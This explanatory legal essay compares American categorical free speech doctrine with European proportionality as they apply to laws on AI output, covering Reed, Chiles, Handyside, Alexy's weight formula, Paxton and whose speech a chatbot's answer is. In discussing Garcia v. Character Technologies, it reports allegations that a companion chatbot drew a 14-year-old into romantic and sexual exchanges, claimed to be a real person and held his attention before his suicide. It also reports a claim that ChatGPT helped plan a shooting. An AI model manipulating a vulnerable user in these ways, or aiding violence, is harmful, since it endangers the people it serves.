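# American and European free speech law and the regulation of AI output

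## Two ways of deciding when speech may be limited

Free speech law limits what a government may do to people because of what they say, write, draw or publish. In the United States, it comes from the First Amendment to the Constitution (1791), which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". The Supreme Court makes the final decision on what that phrase means. Europe has two texts, the European Convention on Human Rights (the Convention) and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights (the Charter). The Convention covers expression in Article 10 and binds 46 states, including the United Kingdom. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints under it. The Charter covers expression in Article 11 and binds the EU's institutions, as well as the 27 member states when they carry out EU law. The EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg enforces it.

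These texts mainly restrain governments. A firm that voluntarily stops its chatbot from discussing a subject does not violate the First Amendment, but a legislature that orders the firm to do so may. Governments have begun to impose such restrictions on the text, images and sound that AI systems produce, and courts have to decide which are valid.

The two most relevant EU laws are the AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA). The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended in July 2026, sorts AI systems by risk and bans a few uses. It places duties on providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and on deployers, who use them professionally. These duties include adding a machine-readable mark, which software can detect, to AI output and disclosing deepfakes. The DSA governs online platforms and search engines, including how they handle reports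 of illegal content and explain decisions to remove content. The largest services must also assess and reduce the risks they create for society, such as risks to elections. The United States has no federal counterpart to either law, and many of its rules on AI output come from the states.

American judges take a categorical approach. They first classify the speech and the law restricting it, then apply the fixed test for that class. European judges ask whether a limit on speech is proportionate, which means it must have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim, be suitable and necessary, and not do more harm than good.

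### The American steps

An American court puts a challenged law through a series of questions.

1. Does the law regulate speech, or conduct? A ban on outdoor fires regulates conduct, even on the day it stops a protester from burning a flag.
2. Does the law reach only speech that the First Amendment leaves unprotected? Judges recognise a short list of such classes. Incitement aims at imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. True threats are serious expressions of an intent to commit unlawful violence. Defamation is a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. Obscenity is sexual material that appeals to prurient interest, is patently offensive and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Fraud and "fighting words" (face-to-face insults likely to provoke a blow) are also on the list.
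3. If the speech has protection, is the law a content-based rule, one that applies to speech because of its subject or message?
4. Which test follows? A content-based rule must pass strict scrutiny: the government has to prove that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. A content-neutral law, or one that burdens speech only incidentally, gets intermediate scrutiny. It must advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. A law that touches only unprotected speech needs a rational basis, meaning a reasonable link to a legitimate aim.

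Limits on advertising have their own test, close to intermediate scrutiny, and so do some laws that compel speech, such as those that require a printed label.

The unprotected classes are narrower than they may look from outside. Most hateful speech falls in none of them, and neither do lies as such. The federal government argued that the old laws on fraud and defamation implied a general power to restrict false statements, but the Court rejected the argument. Even within an unprotected class, a legislature cannot single out speech on particular topics. In *R.A.V. v. St. Paul* (1992), the Court struck down a city ordinance limited to fighting words because it punished only those about race, religion or gender.

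The modern test for whether a law regulates speech based on its content comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015). Gilbert, Arizona, required a permit for outdoor signs but exempted 23 categories. An "ideological" sign could be up to 20 square feet and stay up indefinitely. A sign directing people to a nonprofit group's meeting could be up to six square feet and could be displayed only from 12 hours before the event until one hour after it. Pastor Clyde Reed's church owned no building and met in borrowed spaces such as schools, so each weekend its members put out 15 to 20 signs with the time and address of the service. The town cited the church twice. The lower courts upheld the code because the town had not adopted it out of disagreement with the church's message.

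The justices held that the code was content-based on its face because an official had to read a sign to know which limit applied. The town's motive did not matter, they reasoned, because a later official could use such a law to suppress speech he disliked. A law that looks neutral also counts as content-based if the government can justify it only by referring to what the speech says. The code then failed strict scrutiny. The town cited its appearance and traffic safety, but directional signs were no uglier than ideological ones and probably less distracting to drivers.

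Laws nearly always fail strict scrutiny. G.S. Hans of Cornell Law School, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, cites the Court's 2025 statement that it has held only once in a First Amendment case that a law triggered the test and satisfied it. A lawyer who persuades the court that a rule is content-based has therefore usually won.

The U.S. Supreme Court most recently set out these steps in *Chiles v. Salazar*, decided on 31 March 2026. Colorado had forbidden licensed counsellors to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, and Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who only talks with her clients, sued. The lower courts treated the law as a rule about professional conduct that affected speech incidentally, applied the rational basis test and sided with the state. The justices reversed by eight votes to one. They held that a state cannot turn speech into conduct by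 calling it "treatment", and that a mostly unobjectionable law must still meet the First Amendment in the cases where it restricts speech. Colorado's law also restricted speech by viewpoint as well as subject, since a counsellor could affirm a client's identity but could not help to change it. Viewpoint rules are the most suspect kind of content-based rule. The Court sent the case back for the stricter test, and Howe (2026), in *Supreme Court sides with therapist in challenge to Colorado's ban*, saw a strong hint in the ruling that the ban would fail. NetChoice, an association of internet companies, already interprets the ruling as an answer to legislatures that present a ban on certain AI recommendations as a rule about business conduct.

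### The European steps

The European Court of Human Rights (1976) set out its method for deciding when a state may limit speech in *Handyside v. the United Kingdom*. Richard Handyside, a London publisher, had bought the British rights to *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a Danish handbook for pupils aged twelve and up that included 26 pages on sex. Police seized more than a thousand copies in the spring of 1971. A magistrate convicted Handyside under the Obscene Publications Acts and fined him £25 on each of two charges, and the authorities destroyed the seized books. He complained to the Court, which considered four questions.

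1. Has a public authority interfered with expression? A conviction, a fine or a seizure plainly counts.
2. Does the interference have a basis in law?
3. Does it pursue one of the aims that Article 10 lists? These include national security, public safety, the prevention of crime, the protection of health or morals, and the reputation and rights of others.
4. Is it "necessary in a democratic society"? There must be a pressing social need, the measure must be proportionate to its aim, and the national authorities must give relevant and sufficient reasons.

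The outcome of nearly every dispute depends on whether the restriction was necessary. The European Court of Human Rights has said that "necessary" means less than "indispensable" but more than "useful" or "desirable". It has also said that Article 10 protects ideas that "offend, shock or disturb" as well as welcome ones, and that anyone who exercises the freedom has duties and responsibilities that vary with their situation and the technical means they use. Long before the internet, European law could therefore treat the same words differently depending on how they were communicated.

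Handyside lost. The Court found no uniform European idea of morals and concluded that national authorities were better placed to judge what morals required because they were closer to their own societies. It gave them some latitude, which it called the margin of appreciation, but kept the final review for itself. The book had been published in Denmark, France, Italy and several other countries, circulated freely in Austria and Luxembourg, and led to no convictions in Scotland, yet an English conviction for publishing it did not breach the Convention. CRIN's *Handyside v. the United Kingdom* notes that lawyers mostly quote the case for its generous statement about shocking ideas, regardless of the result.

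The margin varies with the subject of the speech. Foster, in *Fifty years after Handyside*, stresses how wide it was for public morals. The Strasbourg judges leave governments little room to restrict political speech and debate on matters of public interest. They ask the same four questions about a rule on sexual images as about a rule on election commentary, but the rule on sexual images is much more likely to be upheld.

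Under Article 52 of the Charter, a limit on a Charter right must have a basis in law and respect the "essence" of the right, a core that no public interest can override. The limit must also serve an aim that the EU recognises or protect the rights of others, and it must be proportionate. EU judges consider a measure proportionate if it helps achieve the aim, no milder measure would work as well, and its burden does not outweigh its benefit. Where a Charter right corresponds to a Convention right, Article 52 gives it the same meaning and scope, though EU law may protect it further.

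European courts can refuse to protect some speech without weighing the interests on each side. Article 17 of the Convention bars anyone from using its rights to destroy the rights of others, and Article 54 of the Charter has a matching clause. In *Garaudy v. France* (2003), the Strasbourg court relied on Article 17 to dismiss a French writer's complaint about his convictions for denying the Holocaust, without asking whether they were proportionate. Judges keep this exclusion for extreme cases, and it played no part in Handyside's. In *Perinçek v. Switzerland* (2015), they declined to use it against a Turkish politician who had denied the Armenian genocide. They applied the ordinary test instead and found that his conviction had violated Article 10.

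### Balancing as arithmetic

To many American lawyers the last part of proportionality looks like a judge's preference with a longer name. Critics have said the same in Europe. According to *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights*, one main complaint is that balancing robs rights of their force and does not count as a rational method. The best-known reply comes from the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy. Alexy (2003), in *Balancing and Subsumption*, compared balancing with subsumption, the lawyer's word for applying a rule to facts by deduction, and he has set out the structure of a balancing judgment in what he calls the weight formula. In simplified notation it reads:

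W = (I₁ × A₁ × R₁) ÷ (I₂ × A₂ × R₂)

The top of the fraction describes the right that the law limits, here expression. I₁ is how seriously the limit interferes with expression, A₁ is how important expression is in the abstract, and R₁ is how reliable the evidence of the interference is. The bottom describes the competing interest. I₂ is how badly that interest would suffer without the limit, A₂ is its importance in the abstract, and R₂ is how reliable the evidence of that harm is. The law is unconstitutional if W is above 1, because expression then outweighs the competing interest, and constitutional if W is below 1. If W is exactly 1, the judge has no constitutional reason to prefer either side and leaves the legislature's choice in place.

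The I values come in three grades: light (1), moderate (2) and serious (4). Evidence also has three: reliable (1), plausible (½) and not evidently false (¼). With equal abstract weights and reliable evidence on both sides, the possible results are these:

| Interference with speech | Light harm (1) | Moderate harm (2) | Serious harm (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light (1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Moderate (2) | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
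| Serious (4) | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose a legislature forbids chatbots to give step-by-step methods of self-harm. Users can still discuss suicide, ask for help and read medical literature, so a judge might call the interference moderate (2). The harm is serious (4), so W is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5, and the law stands. If the evidence that such answers lead to injuries is only plausible, the harm is discounted to 4 × ½ = 2. W is then 1, a tie, which the legislature wins. If the evidence is merely not evidently false, the harm is discounted to 4 × ¼ = 1, W is 2 and the law fails.

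As long as all the evidence is reliable, any three rising numbers would produce the same winners, because the judge is only comparing grades. Once the evidence factor comes in, the choice of numbers can change the outcome. Using 1, 2, 3 instead of 1, 2, 4 keeps the grades in the same order but breaks the tie in the example. The result becomes 2 ÷ (3 × ½) = 1.33, so the law falls. It therefore matters whether Alexy's scale merely ranks intensities or truly measures them, and no legal text establishes that a serious harm is exactly twice a moderate one. *On Apples and Oranges* debates this question, among others, with the legal scholar Niels Petersen.

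European judges argue in words rather than numbers, and the formula is a theorist's model of their reasoning. It fits some judgments well. In 1992 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reviewed an award of damages against the satirical magazine *Titanic*, which had called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". The judges regarded damages as a grave burden on the magazine. They found the first phrase, read as satire, too slight an injury to justify the award, but let the damages stand for the second, which humiliated a disabled man. On Alexy's scale, the burden on the magazine is 4 in both cases, while the injury to the officer is 2 or less for the first phrase and 4 for the second, a tie. A judge who uses the formula must state how serious she thinks the harm to each side is and how good the evidence is, so a critic can challenge each answer separately.

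### How deep the difference goes

American courts also balance competing interests. Under intermediate scrutiny, they ask whether the government's interest is important and whether the law burdens much more speech than necessary. Both questions would be familiar to a judge on the European Court of Human Rights. Choosing which test to apply can also involve considerable weighing, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025) showed.

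Texas required websites to check that visitors are 18 or older if more than a third of the sites' material is sexual and harmful to minors. Adults, unlike children, have a right to see much of that material. The trial court called the law content-based, applied strict scrutiny and blocked the age check. The appeals court treated the law as a rule about what children may obtain, applied the rational basis test and upheld it. The Supreme Court also upheld it, by six votes to three, but applied intermediate scrutiny. The majority reasoned that a state's power to keep such material from minors includes the power to ask for proof of age, so the burden on adults is incidental.

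The majority's second reason was that strict scrutiny would endanger ordinary identity checks in shops, and that if such checks survived it, the test would become less strict. The majority thus chose its test partly to preserve laws it thought should stand. Justice Elena Kagan, in dissent, argued that the usual steps led straight to strict scrutiny, because the law burdened speech that adults may see and did so based on its content. "Case closed", she wrote, as quoted in Howe (2025), *Court allows Texas' law on age-verification for pornography sites*. She added that a law can survive strict scrutiny.

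Commentators disagree about how far the ruling reaches. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) noted that the test was milder than the one the justices had applied to a similar federal law in 2004. AEI's *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* saw a new exception to strict scrutiny that could erode protection unless lower courts confine it. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment, also titled *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton*, argues that the ruling is already limited, because sexual material is the only kind of speech that is protected for adults and unprotected for children. The logic of that argument seems right. A state can rely on *Paxton* to require age checks for sexual chatbots, but if it wants them for violent or merely upsetting conversations, *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) is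 an obstacle, because the Court there struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors.

Justice Stephen Breyer, who retired in 2022, wanted judges to do the balancing openly. In his opinions he proposed that a judge ask how seriously the law harms speech, how important its objectives are, how far it will achieve them, and whether there are less restrictive ways to do so. These questions are very nearly the same as the European ones. Tsesis's *Justice Breyer's Balanced Reasoning on Free Speech* traces the test through a series of concurrences and dissents and places it in an older dispute. Justice Felix Frankfurter argued for candid weighing in 1951, and Justice Hugo Black answered in 1961 that balancing undermined the whole idea of an inalienable right to speak. Breyer still used categories, but as "rules of thumb", and he accepted strict rules for political and artistic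 speech. Traces of his view appear even in *Chiles*, where Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, wrote that a law that addressed a subject without taking a side on it would have raised a harder question. Many AI rules are laws of that kind.

European law has some fixed rules too. Courts apply Article 17 and the Charter's protection of a right's "essence" without weighing competing interests. The Strasbourg court has also developed firm rules through its cases, such as the rule in *Lingens v. Austria* (1986) that a court may not require a journalist to prove the truth of a value judgment. Frederick Schauer, an American legal philosopher, suggested some twenty years ago that the two systems differ partly because American judges had been deciding speech cases for much longer, and repeated balancing tends to produce fixed rules.

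So the two methods overlap a good deal, but they differ over who loses when the facts are unclear. The law against self-harm instructions shows the difference. In the European example, evidence that was merely plausible produced a tie, and the legislature won. In the United States, the law would face strict scrutiny because it singles out speech by subject, unless the state could bring the instructions under the separate crime of assisting a suicide. Preventing deaths is a compelling interest, but in *Brown* the Court held that the state bears the risk of uncertainty, and that studies showing some correlation between violent games and aggression were not enough. On the same evidence, the American law would probably be struck down. This difference will often decide cases about new technology, because researchers have had little time to measure its effects.

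### The argument over method

One argument for categories is that judges who weigh the value of speech against its harm may do so wrongly, especially when the speaker is unpopular. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010) the Supreme Court refused to let protection depend on an "ad hoc balancing of relative social costs and benefits", because the First Amendment had already settled that question. *US Formalism and EU Proportionality Alternative* (2020) records James Weinstein's fear of "ideological bias" in judicial balancing. The other argument is that speakers will say less if they cannot predict how a court will weigh their words. In *Reed* the Supreme Court accepted that a firm rule will sometimes strike down perfectly reasonable laws, but considered the rule worth having anyway.

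Defenders of this position often point to Europe. Reason's *Should Free Speech Pessimists Look to Europe?* describes a 2017 German law that gave large social networks 24 hours to remove manifestly illegal posts or face fines of up to 50 million euros. The satirical magazine *Titanic* was among the first affected. The article also describes a Hamburg man who called a local politician a "dick" on Twitter and had six police officers at his door three months later. A Hamburg court later ruled the search disproportionate. The proportionality test gave the right answer there, but only after the police had taken his devices, and people who read about the raid may never hear of the ruling. *Reason* also objects that the DSA obliges platforms to act against very broad categories of speech, but the DSA leaves the definition of illegal content to other EU and national laws, so the breadth comes from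 those laws. The worry that platforms have an incentive to remove too much is still fair.

Those who favour proportionality reply that judges who rely on categories still make judgments, but less openly. In *The Free Speech Clause as a Deregulatory Tool*, Tsesis (2024) disputes the claim that the unprotected classes of speech were fixed in 1791. He dates fighting words to 1942, the current incitement test to 1969 and obscenity doctrine to 1973, and attributes them to judges weighing speech against harm. He also argues that *Reed*, taken literally, endangers many ordinary rules, such as those on drug labels and hazardous substance warnings. In *Conversion therapy and professional speech*, Erwin Chemerinsky compares pairs of rulings on what doctors and lawyers may say, finds them impossible to reconcile, and concludes that they depend on the justices' opinion of each law. He still opposes looser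 rules, objecting that Kagan's approach in *Chiles* would substantially reduce the protection of speech.

Categories can also leave out competing rights. In Europe, a person whom a deepfake humiliates, or whose reputation a false answer ruins, has a right of her own that the judge must weigh. An American court considers her, if at all, as part of the government's interest. Proportionality has a corresponding weakness, which its supporters concede. Tsesis quotes the constitutional scholar Grégoire Webber, who sees "no obvious agreement as to what is to be balanced". The case law on Danish schoolbooks would give a company lawyer little help in predicting a Strasbourg judgment on a new kind of AI product.

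Jamal Greene of Columbia Law School objects that when a right is close to absolute wherever it applies, the parties stop discussing whether the government has good reasons and fight over whether the right applies at all. Hans describes the same habit in litigation, where challengers strain to describe whatever a law regulates as speech and the government insists that it is only conduct. An American challenge to a rule on AI output can therefore depend heavily on whether the output counts as speech, a question that a European court would usually pass over quickly.

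## Is a model's answer speech, and whose?

Before choosing a free speech test, an American judge must decide whether the law restricts speech, which lawyers call the question of coverage. The First Amendment covers an activity if a court must apply some free speech test to restrictions on it, even if the speaker then loses. Coverage is harder to decide for a chatbot's answer than for a newspaper article, because no person chose the chatbot's words. Any free speech right might belong to the model, the company that developed it, the user who typed the prompt, or whoever reads the answer.

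### Garcia v. Character Technologies

An American judge first considered the question in a case about a child's death. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in a federal court in Florida. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional people, celebrities and roles such as a therapist. According to her complaint, which the judge had to accept as true at that stage of the case, he grew attached to characters from *Game of Thrones*, exchanged romantic and sexual messages with them, and withdrew from his family and his basketball team. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after a last exchange with one of the characters. Garcia alleged, among other things, that the app was a defective product and that the company had deceived its users.

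In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the defendants argued that the First Amendment barred every claim because the chatbot's output was speech that users had a right to receive. Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida first let the company rely on its users' rights. People in court can normally assert only their own rights, but judges make exceptions for sellers. Conway thought Character Technologies was in a similar position to the beer vendor in *Craig v. Boren* (1976), who was allowed to challenge an Oklahoma law that stopped her selling to young men but not to young women of the same age.

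The company still had to show that there was speech for its users to receive. It compared its characters to those in video games and to people on social media, both of which had won First Amendment protection. Conway replied that the company had to explain how its chatbot was like a video game. The Supreme Court had protected games in *Brown* because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot. The company, she wrote, had failed to articulate "why words strung together by an LLM are speech" (LLMs, or large language models, generate chatbots' text). At that stage she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech, and most of Garcia's claims went forward.

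Conway left open whether the First Amendment covers AI output, though both critics and admirers have suggested that her ruling decided more. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on the Technology & Marketing Law Blog, law professor Eric Goldman pointed to the ruling's words "at this stage" and guessed that the company's lawyers would take them as an invitation to try again once there was evidence. The free speech group FIRE wanted a higher court to step in sooner, warning in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that early decisions on a new medium can become defaults that last for decades.

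No appeal court ruled in Garcia's case. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed "in principle" to settle it and several similar cases (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The court then dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case (JURIST, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*). Conway's order still stands, but as a trial judge's order it doesn't bind other courts.

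### Moody v. NetChoice and Justice Barrett's question

Conway took much of her reasoning from *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about Florida and Texas laws that restricted the power of large social media platforms to remove, demote or label their users' posts. The justices sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered the full range of situations the laws applied to. A majority nevertheless said that a platform expresses itself when it excludes some posts and ranks the rest under its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does, and that the First Amendment bars a state from interfering merely because it would prefer a different balance of views.

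Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority but raised some doubts. She reasoned that if people at a platform decide to exclude a message and write an algorithm to find it, the algorithm carries out their choice. She was less sure about an algorithm that shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like. She also asked, without answering, whether a human being with First Amendment rights makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leave a language model to determine which posts those are. Conway thought Character.AI's output was closer to these doubtful cases than to the deliberate exclusion of a message.

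That step is open to question. Barrett was discussing platforms that sort other people's posts, where the sorting is the platform's only expression. A chatbot produces sentences, and a reader can find ideas in them whether or not anybody selected them. Barrett's question therefore bears on the developer's rights, but Character Technologies had relied on its users' rights. Christian Dobson Santiago, in *The Listener's First Amendment* (2026), finds it odd that the company could assert a right to receive speech that the court would not yet call speech.

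Judges have since divided over algorithms along the line Barrett drew. The technology writer Mike Masnick reported that in June 2026 Judge Robert Hinkle, who is again hearing the Florida half of *Moody*, sent the dispute towards trial but again treated content moderation as protected. In August a federal judge in San Jose refused to block SB 976, California's law on addictive feeds. According to Stanciuc's *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (2026), the judge reasoned that a personalised feed for minors is a "mirror" of their own interests and not speech. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) attacked the result that a platform expresses itself when it blocks a post but not when it recommends one.

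If other judges apply the same distinction to chatbots, they may treat different outputs of the same chatbot differently. A refusal that the developer trained into the model looks like blocking, while an answer that the model has adapted to please a particular user looks more like mirroring the user's preferences.

### Four possible holders of the right

No American court has given a model free speech rights, and Conway rejected the idea in a footnote, citing *Miles v. City Council of Augusta* (1983). In that case, the owners of Blackie, a "talking" cat they exhibited for money, challenged a city business licence. The appeal court refused to hear a claim that the city had infringed Blackie's freedom of speech, because a cat is not a "person". At a September panel held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology said, "Robots don't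 have First Amendment rights." Even if models had such rights, they could not use them to resist retraining by their developers, because the First Amendment restricts only the government.

Companies have First Amendment rights, and *Moody* gives AI developers a promising argument that a model's output is their speech. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, written for the think tank TechFreedom, compares developers to editors because they choose the training data, set the objectives and write the guardrails. He recalls that when Google's image generator produced Black Nazis and Asian Vikings in early 2024, people blamed Google for a message, and Google changed the product. The argument works best against laws that dictate which opinions a model may express. In July 2025 the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to use only "neutral" models that do not favour "ideological dogmas" such as diversity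 programmes. A government has some freedom to choose what it buys, but imposing the same requirement on every model sold in the country would dictate the content of private products.

The developer's free speech claim is weaker for a single answer than for the model as a whole. Nobody at Character Technologies chose the last message that Sewell Setzer received. In *Intentionally Unintentional*, Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) argue that an output may be the developer's speech only if the developer directed the model to produce something particular. Otherwise, they argue, any firm could turn its output into protected speech by adding a trivial filter. Barthold answers with *Hurley* (1995), in which the Supreme Court protected the organisers of a Boston parade although they had let in many groups without editing their themes. He also mentions Jackson Pollock, who did not know exactly where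 his paint would land. But Pollock looked at the canvas before he exhibited it, whereas no one at an AI company reads a chatbot's answer before the user does.

The theory also has a drawback for the developer, because a firm that claims every answer as its own expression will find it harder to disown the false or dangerous ones. Goldman observed that the defendants in *Garcia* did not clearly claim to be publishers, which left their First Amendment role uncertain.

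One theory is that the user is the speaker. Someone who prompts a model for a satirical video, edits the result and posts it is speaking, and the model is her tool. Governments cannot avoid the First Amendment by restricting the tools of speech. At the congressional panel, Barthold, by then at NetChoice, compared a rule on models to a tax on a newspaper's ink and paper. This is the least controversial theory, and it protects most of what people publish with the help of AI. It gives little protection to a private answer that the user could not predict and does not repeat, such as a chatbot's diagnosis of a rash, because the user is not its author.

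The reader's free speech claim to a model's answer has the best precedents. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that made the Post Office hold "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee sent back a card asking for it. The Court found that the law burdened the addressee's rights, and Justice William Brennan noted in a concurrence that the senders were foreign governments whose own claims were doubtful. In *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy* (1976), the Court struck down a ban on advertising prescription drug prices, largely because customers had a keen interest in knowing them. Barthold also cites *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Court refused to hold a bookseller strictly liable for the contents of every book in his shop, since he would stock fewer books and the public would have less to read. By the same logic,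 a law that frightens a developer into withholding answers restricts the people who would have read them.

The listener theory is hard to limit. Almost any product can emit words, so a company could challenge ordinary consumer protection rules on its customers' behalf. Critics compare this danger to *Lochner v. New York* (1905), in which the Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours in the name of freedom of contract. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), data companies defeated a Vermont privacy law by persuading the Court to treat the sale of doctors' prescribing records as speech.

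Dobson Santiago proposes to limit the theory by separating what a system expresses from how its makers built it. *Garcia* offers some support. Conway treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims arose from its design, such as the lack of age checks or of a way to report problems, and not from the ideas in the conversations. A missing age check is easy to classify as design. Garcia also objected to the characters' human mannerisms, such as stuttering and insisting that they were real people, which are harder to classify because they consist of words. Dobson Santiago concedes this difficulty, noting that a lawnmower without a blade guard is defective whatever it communicates, while the defect in a chatbot built to hold a lonely teenager's attention lies in what it tells him.

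### Whether speech needs someone who means it

Scholars who favour coverage usually rely on more than one theory. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that AI programs have no rights of their own, but that their output should be protected because of the rights of the companies that create them and the people who use them. They put more weight on users, who both listen and speak. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) took a similar view and called Conway's ruling a mistake.

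Atkinson and colleagues reject the assumption these theories share, that a model's output is speech. A language model repeatedly predicts which fragment of text is likely to come next until the answer is long enough. They argue that it does not intend to communicate anything, that speech in the constitutional sense requires such an intention, and that a listener cannot have a right to receive speech that does not exist. They also point out that no binding American decision has protected material made without significant, intentional human involvement. TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, made the same argument about intent to Conway in a brief for outside groups.

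Atkinson and colleagues also reject the argument that a model's answers are speech because the model is code. That argument relies on *Junger v. Daley* (2000), in which a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But a trained model consists of numerical weights that nobody wrote to convey ideas to other programmers. Even in *Junger*, the court applied only intermediate scrutiny, because the export rule at issue was aimed at what the encryption code did rather than what it expressed.

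The best reply is that a reader can find meaning in a text whatever happened inside the machine that produced it. A person who reads a clear explanation of her tax bill has received information that she can believe, doubt or repeat. *Lamont* shows that a reader can have a right to receive speech even when the sender has no right of its own. Atkinson and colleagues can fairly answer that human beings wrote the magazine in *Lamont* and that the pharmacists' prices came from pharmacists. Barthold admits that the Supreme Court has sometimes described the right to hear as completing a speaker's right to speak. At other times it has valued the flow of information for its own sake, and no precedent requires a judge to choose one line over the other.

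Both sides therefore also argue from consequences. Atkinson and colleagues fear that First Amendment coverage would cripple regulation. Requiring developers to obtain a licence before release could count as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens, which courts almost never allow. Rules against bomb instructions could meet the same objection. Supporters of coverage reply that it does not confer immunity. When a radio host named Mark Walters sued OpenAI over a false ChatGPT answer that accused him of embezzlement, a Georgia judge applied the ordinary law of defamation, including the fault rules that the First Amendment imposes. This reply is weaker for harmful answers that don't fit an old category such as defamation. For example, a law that forbade companion chatbots to urge children to keep secrets from their parents would apply because of what the chatbot told the child, so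 it would face strict scrutiny and probably be struck down.

Barthold has the opposite fear, and his case is strong. If output is not speech, a legislature needs only a rational basis to dictate what hundreds of millions of people read when they ask about an election, a war or a vaccine. Atkinson and colleagues count the government's greater freedom to regulate as a benefit, but the officials who have that freedom will sometimes be ones the reader would not have chosen.

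The precedents seem to support the listener's claim for answers that inform, explain or argue. The claim is much weaker for companion chatbots, whose makers may have designed them mainly to keep a user talking. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a group that usually favours regulation, told the congressional panel that some of what developers do is expressive and a lot of it is not. The courts will probably reach the same view after many cases. One possible test is already before a federal court in Florida. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports on a woman whose husband died in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University and who says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it.

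### Why Europeans worry less about coverage

The argument from listeners' rights is easier to make in Europe, because the European texts protect receiving information directly and a lawyer does not need to derive that right from the speaker's. Article 10 of the Convention protects the freedom "to receive and impart information and ideas", and Article 11 of the Charter repeats the phrase. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty that the United States has also ratified, adds a right to seek information, through any medium a person chooses.

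The Strasbourg court has also read Article 10 broadly. In *Autronic AG v. Switzerland* (1990), a Swiss electronics company wanted to demonstrate its satellite dishes at a trade fair by receiving a Soviet television programme. The authorities refused permission, and the government argued that the company was interested only in selling dishes, not in the programme's content. The Court held that Article 10 applied because it protects the means of receiving information as well as the information itself, and found a violation. A company that offers people access to a model could build on that reasoning.

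Bassini (2025), in *Speech without a Speaker*, gives the fullest European argument for covering AI output under free speech law. Copyright law looks for a human author, but he thinks protected speech can exist without a human speaker. The usual reasons for protecting speech are that it helps people fulfil themselves, serves democracy and advances the search for truth. In his view none of these rules out machine output, though he doubts how strongly they support covering it. He relies more on distrust of government control over what people read, which applies equally whether a person or a machine produced the text.

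Bassini also observes that American scholars have written far more than Europeans about whether algorithms produce speech. One reason is that whether something counts as speech can decide an American case, whereas in Europe it only determines whether courts go on to weigh the competing rights. In a 2013 case about Google's autocomplete function, for example, Germany's Federal Court of Justice did not dwell on whether an automatic suggestion was anyone's speech. People who typed a businessman's name had seen suggestions that linked him to Scientology and fraud. The court weighed his right to his reputation against Google's freedom of expression and of business, and held that Google would be liable only if it failed to act after learning of the violation.

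Coverage under Article 10 still has some value for a European challenger, because without it a government would not have to show that a restriction on a chatbot was necessary in a democratic society. Who holds the right can also affect the weighing. A judge may call the interference light if it affects only a reader who can find the same information in a library, but it is more serious if the rule also stops a citizen from publishing a political cartoon she made with the model.

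### From coverage to the next test

American judges sometimes uphold a law without deciding whether the First Amendment applies to it. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court assumed that the First Amendment applied to a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app, and upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny. A judge who thinks an AI rule would survive that test can do the same, but she must decide the question if the rule would pass as a regulation of products and fail as a regulation of speech.

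In the table below, the row for output that is not covered concerns only the model's answer. A user who adopts and publishes that answer has her own free speech claim.

| Status of the output | United States | Convention | EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered, and the rule depends on subject or message | Strict scrutiny | Legal basis, legitimate aim and necessity; little room for the state on political speech, more on morals | Article 52 of the Charter: legal basis, respect for the essence of the right, recognised aim, proportionality |
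| Covered, and the rule ignores subject and message | Intermediate scrutiny | The same questions, though the interference will often be lighter | The same test, with the same allowance |
| Within an unprotected class, such as true threats or obscenity | Rational basis, unless the law singles out particular topics or views within the class | Usually the same questions; Article 17 excludes only extreme cases | Usually the same test; Article 54 excludes only extreme cases |
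| Not covered | Rational basis | Article 10 drops out; other rights, such as the user's private life, may still apply | Article 11 drops out; the developer's freedom to conduct a business and the general principle of proportionality still apply |

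## Banning one kind of output: tools that undress people in photographs

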